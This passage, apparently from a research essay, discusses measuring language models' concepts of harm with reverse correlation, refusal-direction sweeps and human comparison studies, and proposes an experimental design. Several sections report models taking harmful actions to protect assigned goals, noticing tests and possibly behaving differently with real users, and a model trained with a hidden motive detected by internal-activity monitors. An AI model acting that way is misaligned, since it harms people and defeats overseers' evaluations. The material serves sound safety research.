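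Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and many of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, possibly because such words often appear in the rejected answers that reward models are trained on.

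Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data included 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a model and people put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78 per cent. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. But the visitors chose to take part, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, so the difference between models and people does not come only from the models' values.

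In the sweep, many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both, so "worst" is not simply the reverse of "best". This supports the earlier objection to treating the average of rejected stimuli as a picture of the opposite category. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although this held in fewer of the models after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were.

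This method measures the response to every stimulus in a very small space, with no sampling error. It is not reverse correlation, because nothing varies at random and nobody has to infer the weights from an average. The method's weakness is that a reward model normally scores whole replies, so the score of a word on its own may be a poor predictor of its effect in a sentence.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) come closer to reverse correlation. They measured how individual words affect whether a chatbot refuses a request. They began with 96 requests and 24 pairs of words, each with a harm-related word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each request, recorded the model's internal state just before its reply, and subtracted the state for the neutral word from the state for the harm-related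 one. The average difference gave a direction in the model's internal state. Shifts along this direction predicted changes in refusal for words and requests that had not been used to find it.

They then added 71,583 words, one at a time, to 48 harmless requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the model's internal state along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime moved it furthest towards refusal. The word rankings from two separate halves of the requests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. For 40 words from across the whole range, a word's place in the table correlated at 0.92 with its measured effect on refusals of new requests.

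However, the table depends on the requests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweep with 40 harmless requests that the model almost never refuses, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.32. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. The requests play the same role as the base image in a study of faces, and a high correlation between halves of one set of requests does not show that the result would hold for another set. The tables for the other seven models had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the first model's table, though 60 words were in the top 1 per cent of all eight.

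Like a classification image, the direction is a difference between averages. But the experimenters chose the words that produced it, and the sweep then measured each word separately instead of inferring its weight from random combinations. The method also requires access to the model's internal state. Gaussian noise would be an inefficient way to find such a direction, because shifts of the same size in random directions changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points.

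When added words with large shifts led the model to refuse harmless requests, it treated the word as part of what the user wanted, rather than as noise, in 98.6 per cent of the refusals. The table therefore mixes the model's reaction to wording with its reaction to a changed request. The sweep also took about 3.4 million measurements, at 48 requests per word, so no group of people could realistically do the same task.

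### What counts as a participant

In a study of people, each participant is a new sample from the population. With a language model, an experimenter can repeat the task with a new random seed, a new wording, or a new model, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

A new seed gives another answer from the same observer, so Zhu and colleagues' four chains are like four sessions with one person. Comparing them shows whether the chains have converged, but not whether another model would give the same result.

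Rewording the question tests whether the result depends on how the experimenter asked it. "Which is more harmful?" and "Which is more dangerous?" might produce different templates, so to make a claim about a model's idea of harm in general, the experimenter needs a sample of reasonable wordings and should report how much the templates vary among them.

A new model is the nearest equivalent to a new person, but models are often related. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens alike, even after controlling for leaderboard position. Ten models built on two base models are therefore less informative than ten unrelated ones. Two versions of the same chatbot are probably even more alike, but a result for one may not apply to the next.

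Suppose an experimenter wants the average weight that language models give to alarming wording. If M models each get W wordings of their own, and each wording gets R runs, the standard error is

√(s²(models)/M + s²(wordings)/(MW) + s²(runs)/(MWR))

where each s is the standard deviation from that source. If all three are 0.10, then 500 runs of one model with one wording give a standard error of 0.14. Ten models with five wordings each and ten runs per wording also take 500 runs, but the standard error is only 0.035. If the claim is about one named model, the first term disappears, and the experimenter should spend the runs on more wordings.

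Harrison and colleagues passed chains from one participant to the next to find what a group has in common. Passing a chain between models or wordings would likewise produce a blend and hide any disagreement among them. Running a separate chain for each model or wording can reveal that disagreement.

### The first option and the temperature

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. If the order is random, this only shortens the estimated template, as guessing does.

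Adaptive sampling is more sensitive to a bias towards the first option. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good options 88 per cent of the time, which means the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of that option. In a chain with only two stimuli, one three times as probable as the other, an unbiased model's choices would make the chain visit the more probable one three times as often. With the bias, and with the two options shown in random order, the ratio falls to 1.65, so the model's concept looks vaguer than it is. If the new stimulus were always shown first, the ratio would be 1.35.

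Zhu and colleagues randomised the order, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter can show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds, which cancels a constant bias. If only the answers are available, the experimenter can instead require the model to pick the new stimulus in both orders before the chain moves to it. This also cancels the bias, but the chain converges to a distribution proportional to p² instead of p.

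*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It divides the log-odds, so in a two-option chain

γ = 1 / temperature

At a temperature of 0.5 the chain converges to p², and at zero the model always picks the option it rates higher. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which samples answers from the model's learned probabilities. These follow the Barker rule only if the model's odds of answering "A" match the relative probabilities of the two colours, which its training doesn't guarantee. For a model that reasons before it answers, most of the randomness may be in the reasoning, so temperature no longer has this simple relation to γ.

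The width of a model's distribution therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Lowering the temperature makes the model's concept of a strawberry look narrower, and averaging people's answers makes their concept look narrower too. Hsu and colleagues note that γ changes the relative probabilities of examples but not their order, so it is safer to compare how people and a model rank examples by typicality. Similarly, temperature doesn't change the direction of a linear observer's classification image.

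## Comparing people's and models' ideas of harm

A developer could use reverse correlation to find out, before releasing a model, that it judges harm by features that people consider less important. The argument that this would work has five premises:

1. Harm has a template, in people and in the model, that their choices can reveal.
2. People's templates are similar enough to compare a model with.
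3. The attributes that vary in the experiment include the ones that matter.
4. The model's choices in the experiment predict its behaviour in use.
5. The comparison shows something that researchers would miss by asking the model, running ordinary tests or reading its internal activity.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment for harm, so the evidence for each premise comes from related studies.

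### Choices about harm follow a pattern

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two harms was more severe, using pairs from a list of 18. They gave each harm a severity score, assuming that the further apart two scores are, the more likely the model is to pick the harm with the higher one. The scores put 98 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the model's answers. A single scale of severity therefore describes nearly all of the model's choices, which would be unlikely if it judged each pair by a different standard.

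A consistent scale doesn't show which features make a harm severe, or that their effects simply add up. Consent, for example, matters little for a haircut and a great deal for surgery, but a template has only one weight for consent, equal to its average effect across the requests in the experiment. An experimenter could add a weight for every pair of attributes, but 20 attributes form 190 pairs. By the scaling formula, even a perfectly consistent observer would then have to make about 3,000 choices for the estimated template to have a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, which a model can do but few people would.

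### How much people agree

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, studied where people agree and disagree about harmful requests. They took 5,692 test prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to clearly harmful. Other models labelled the versions for 16 kinds of harmful action, 7 kinds of harmful effect and 39 kinds of human value, such as a right to privacy. Li and colleagues then selected 150 prompts that covered a wide range of these categories, with nearly two-thirds from the middle three levels of harm. A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 (asking about the weather) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders).

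Forty-two features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent of the variance in ratings. Harm to children, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, and psychological and social harm with lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible danger than to indirect harm. However, they did not vary the features independently, so some of the weights may reflect other features that tended to occur with the labelled ones.

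The remaining 73 per cent includes disagreement between people, the effects of features that nobody labelled, and each person's own inconsistency. People disagreed especially about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range. One divisive prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

Some of this disagreement would disappear if people chose between two requests instead of rating them. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones, but a tendency to rate everything higher or lower doesn't affect which of two requests someone considers worse. Disagreement about the weights would remain, but the differences Li and colleagues could link to people's backgrounds were small. For example, political affiliation slightly changed how much harm to children affected the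 ratings. Together, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits.

Other differences between people were harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 either one person's ratings of 100 prompts or the average ratings, and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 more. The average error was about 20 points with the person's own ratings and 25 with the averages. The improvement may come partly from learning how high the person tends to rate, but probably also from learning what the person cares about. People therefore seem to share enough to make a comparison possible, as long as it includes the range of individual templates as well as the average.

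The evidence is against having a language model play the hundred people, although it would be cheaper. The inkblot study, *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also measured how stereotyped the answers were, both when people and models gave their own interpretations and when they predicted those of a social group. It had its two models, GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model, classify each set of answers as coming from one of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, so guessing would be right half the time.

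The classifiers were right 46 to 60 per cent of the time on people's own interpretations, so the groups hardly differed, and 57 to 79 per cent of the time on people's predictions about groups. People exaggerated, but their predictions were still varied and based on real tendencies. The models' predictions were much easier to classify, with the classifiers right up to 99.9 per cent of the time, and had little connection with how either people or the models themselves interpreted the pictures. Training the models on real participants' answers did not solve the problem.

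These models are small, and more capable ones might do better. Still, the result is a reason to recruit real people, and to ask the model "Which request is more harmful?" rather than "Which would most people find more harmful?" The two questions may reveal different templates.

### Whether the list covers what matters

Experimenters can start with attributes based on categories like those in PluriHarms and add whatever people mention when they explain their judgements. But even that long list left most of the variance in ratings unexplained, and people respond to details that a list could easily omit. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people became more willing to accept breaking a rule when a scenario included extra details about relationships, emotions or consequences. Relationships had the largest effect, yet a list about injuries and crimes might not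 include them.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 standard scenarios, but less well after small changes of wording. For example, people rated campaigning to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. An experiment that varied the number of prisoners and the length of their sentences, but not their guilt, would have missed this difference.

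### From choices to actions

A model might identify the more harmful of two requests and then answer both. The fourth premise therefore requires a link between judging and acting, and Jaipersaud and Creager tested several parts of it. They combined 14 goals with the 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in which the model could keep an assigned goal only by causing harm. They already had severity scores for the harms and obtained importance scores for the goals in the same way. A weighted sum of the two scores explained 56 per cent of the variance in how strongly the model favoured harm in conflicts left out of the analysis. Simple judgements of severity therefore helped predict choices in a different task.

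The model also usually acted on its choice. When Jaipersaud and Creager inserted a choice in favour of harm into the transcript and told the model to act, it took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent after an inserted refusal.

The connection was weaker in more realistic settings. Embedding 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios made the model more reluctant to cause harm and changed the order of the conflicts somewhat (rank correlation 0.69). In a simulated mailbox, the model took the harmful action in 45 per cent of runs when the prompt stated all the facts and the harmful option, in 25 per cent when it had to work out which action would preserve its goal, and in 3 per cent when it also had to find the facts. In 84 per cent of these last runs, it neither took the harmful action nor refused. A template for harm could not have predicted this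 drop, because the drop depended largely on whether the model ever reached the decision.

All these results come from one model, which is well behind the best current models. They suggest that a template may show which situations a model treats as worse, but not how often it will cause harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, and studies how the gap depends on the way researchers elicit those preferences.

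Giving the choice consequences may reduce the gap. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. An experimenter could have a model choose which of two requests to answer, and then answer it. But that choice would depend on more than harm. The models in the study chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, so a model might avoid a request because it is boring rather than harmful.

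### What ordinary tests miss

Ordinary tests can show that a model and people disagree without showing why. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rank three small models' replies to 984 prompts by harmfulness. Three leading models of 2024 ranked the same replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leading models' rankings overlapped with one another's by 0.70 to 0.79, but with the students' by only 0.53 to 0.60. The students also judged more of the replies harmful.

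The gap varied by model. On 85 prompts that experts also ranked, the students' overlap was 0.66 with the experts and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that model agreed with the students about as well as the experts did. It agreed less well with the experts, at 0.57. These scores don't show what caused the disagreements. In one example from Atil and colleagues, Llama 3.1 gave the worst rating to a reply that described only the setting of a robbery, without details such as how to approach the victim. Llama may have reacted to the atmosphere rather than the danger. One example can't establish that, but a comparison of templates could.

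Ordinary tests can also miss a difference. In the earlier example, people weighted danger at 0.8 and alarming wording at 0.6, a model had those weights swapped, and they disagreed on 9 per cent of random trials. But in ordinary requests, dangerous content and alarming wording tend to go together. If the two correlate at 0.8, the disagreement falls to 3 per cent, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

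Agreement on an overall judgement can also hide differences in the judgements behind it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with people who had read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much ratings of the doctor changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping silent:

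| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated reporting the fraud as a sign of better character. But people also suspected some hostility, while the models inferred a greater wish to help. Hostility was also less closely related to the rating of the doctor's character in four of the five models than in people.

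This study supports the idea that similar judgements can be made for different reasons, but it also weakens the case for reverse correlation, because Wu and Dreher found the difference by asking about motives directly. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" also exposed a difference without any random variation. If researchers already suspect one feature, they can test it more easily with a few matched pairs. Reverse correlation is more useful when they have twenty possible features and want to know how much each one counts relative to the others. It also doesn't rely on an observer's account of its own reasons. In studies of people, though, reverse correlation and direct questions led to the same conclusion only about half the time, and it is not clear which was right.

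### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot gives more weight to alarming wording than people do. The experimenter chooses 20 attributes. Ten describe what might happen: how severe, likely, imminent and long-lasting the injury would be, how many people it would affect, how young they are, how far they have agreed to the risk, how close they are to the person asking, how serious a crime it would be, and how much the answer would add to what anyone can find online. The other ten describe how the request reads: its alarming words, politeness, length, formality, jargon, misspellings, urgency, emotion, fictional framing and claims to professional expertise.

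For each request, a computer draws a level from 1 to 5 for each attribute independently, with the middle levels most common. A language model then writes a request to match, but it may not follow the levels exactly. In PluriHarms, the intended level of harm had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with people's ratings. The model might also use more alarming words when the danger is high. A separate group of people therefore rates the finished requests on each attribute without seeing the intended levels, and the analysis uses these ratings. Regression can separate two attributes that still vary together, but a correlation of 0.5 makes their weights as uncertain as if a quarter of the choices were missing.

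People and the model then see two requests at a time and choose the more harmful one. They all get the same instructions. In *StereoTales* (2026), 247 people and a set of models also got the same instructions and answered the same questions about how harmful various stereotypes were. The order of the two requests is random for people, and the model judges each pair in both orders. For each pair, the experimenter subtracts one request's attributes from the other's and regresses the choices on the 20 differences.

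By the scaling formula, a perfectly consistent observer needs to make about 280 choices for the estimated template to have a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. If a quarter of the answers are random, the observer needs about 490. At 15 seconds per choice, 490 choices take about two hours, so each of the 100 participants would come for two sessions.

To check reliability, the experimenter divides each person's choices at random into two sets of 245 and estimates a template from each. If a quarter of the answers are random, the two estimates should correlate at about 0.82. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability of the full set:

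2 × 0.82 / (1 + 0.82) = 0.90

The square root of 0.90 is 0.95, the intended correlation with the true template. If the two halves agree much less than this, the person was less consistent than expected and needs more trials.

For the null comparison, the model also chooses the more *alarming* request in each pair. If its templates for harm and alarm differ no more than they do after its answers are randomly swapped, the experiment can't detect a separate template for harm.

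To compare the model with people, the experimenter correlates each person's template with the average of the other 99, correlates the model's template with the people's average, and corrects all the correlations for reliability. The model is unusual if fewer than five of the 100 people are as far from the average as it is. The experimenter should also repeat the model's part of the experiment with several wordings of the question.

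The last step tests the templates on ordinary requests, which people or software rate on the same 20 attributes. If the model's template and people's average template predict opposite choices for 3 per cent of pairs, the experimenter needs about 3,000 pairs to find 90 such cases. The model and a new group of people then judge those 90. If the model's choices on these pairs were unrelated to its estimated template, they would match the template's predictions on 55 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The new participants should mostly choose the opposite of what the model's template predicts. If they don't, the difference between the templates may be limited to artificial requests.

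### An attribute that is not on the list

This design uses few choices because it estimates only 20 weights, but it can't discover a 21st attribute. Suppose the model also reacts to the mention of a foreign country. If the requests mention countries at random, this reaction will look like inconsistency. If the writer tends to mention them in urgent requests, the estimated weight for urgency will include the reaction. If no request mentions a country, the reaction won't affect the results.

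If a model answers consistently, the experimenter can partly check whether the list of attributes is complete. With a complete list, 280 choices should be enough to predict about 90 per cent of the model's choices on new pairs. If the list omits an attribute with a weight of 0.6, and the listed ones have a combined weight of 0.8, this falls to about 77 per cent. The shortfall could mean that an attribute is missing, though it doesn't show which one, or that the listed attributes don't simply add up. With people, random answers cause the same shortfall, so the experimenter would have to repeat some pairs to measure how consistent each person is.

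The experimenter can then read the requests that the template predicted wrongly, think of new attributes and run the experiment again. This is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing what those requests have in common. Averaging pixels did not require anyone to guess that the outline of a dominant face would matter.

### Deception and trustworthiness

Other concepts that matter for safety are harder to study this way. People may not share enough of a template for trustworthiness, for example. Shared opinion accounted for less than 4 per cent of the reliable variation in how trustworthy people found faces. People may agree more about trustworthy behaviour, but those judgements depend on motives, and Wu and Dreher's models differed from people on motives.

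Deception does not fit a simple weighted sum. Suppose someone says a door is locked or unlocked, and also believes it is locked or unlocked. The statement is a lie if it contradicts the belief. If both vary at random, half of the statements are lies regardless of what the person says, and also regardless of what they believe. An observer who identifies every lie correctly would therefore have a weight of zero on both the statement and the belief.

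The experimenter can fix this by adding an attribute for whether the statement contradicts the belief. But that requires knowing beforehand what makes something a lie, and real deception also includes true but misleading statements and strategic silence. No published study seems to have used this method to estimate a template for deception.

Models may also understand abstract concepts differently from people in general. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and models associate with abstract concepts. The models mentioned more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The best models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.37, compared with 0.92 between people. The models' answers were also more like one another's than like people's. A list of attributes from a model alone might therefore leave out much of what people consider important.

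### A model that recognises the test

Hundreds of pairs of odd requests, each pair followed by the same question, look nothing like normal use. A model that recognised the experiment could answer as it expects people to answer, then behave differently with real users. Its measured template would closely match people's, and the reliability check would not reveal the problem, because the model could answer this way consistently.

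Models seem to notice when researchers are testing them, often without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In an evaluation of destructive behaviour while coding, the translations showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26 per cent for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent for real conversations. These results don't show that suspicion changed Claude's answers, but they are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

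One precaution is to send each request in a new conversation, without asking about harm, and record whether the model refuses. Refusals are also closer to the behaviour that matters. However, the experimenter needs many more requests if the model refuses nearly all or nearly none of them, and the model can refuse for reasons other than harm, such as a rule about medical advice. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also estimate one template from trials where that activity shows signs of suspicion and another from trials where it doesn't.

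### Reading the model's internal activity

The same tool is also an alternative to reverse correlation. It uses two extra copies of the model. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, but the explanations still became more informative as it went on. For example, they could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context.

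The tool has a clear advantage over reverse correlation here, because an experimenter might never have put the user's apparent gender on a list of attributes. In another test, automated investigators tried to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it. Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes contain made-up details, and that each one takes hundreds of tokens.

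Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is investing in such tools. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so researchers may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

Reverse correlation doesn't need a model's written reasoning, because even unstated reasons can affect the model's choices. It also works without access to the model's internals. Ku and colleagues point out that people outside the company can study only the behaviour of many leading systems. People and models can also take the same test, whereas nobody can translate a person's brain activity into comparable explanations. An explanation may mention both danger and alarming wording without showing how much each contributed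 to the decision.

For researchers who do have access, the two methods work better together. They could translate the model's internal activity into explanations for the requests where the template mispredicts its choice, then add the attributes those explanations mention to a new round of choices. If an explanation wrongly mentions an attribute the model doesn't use, that attribute's weight should be close to zero.
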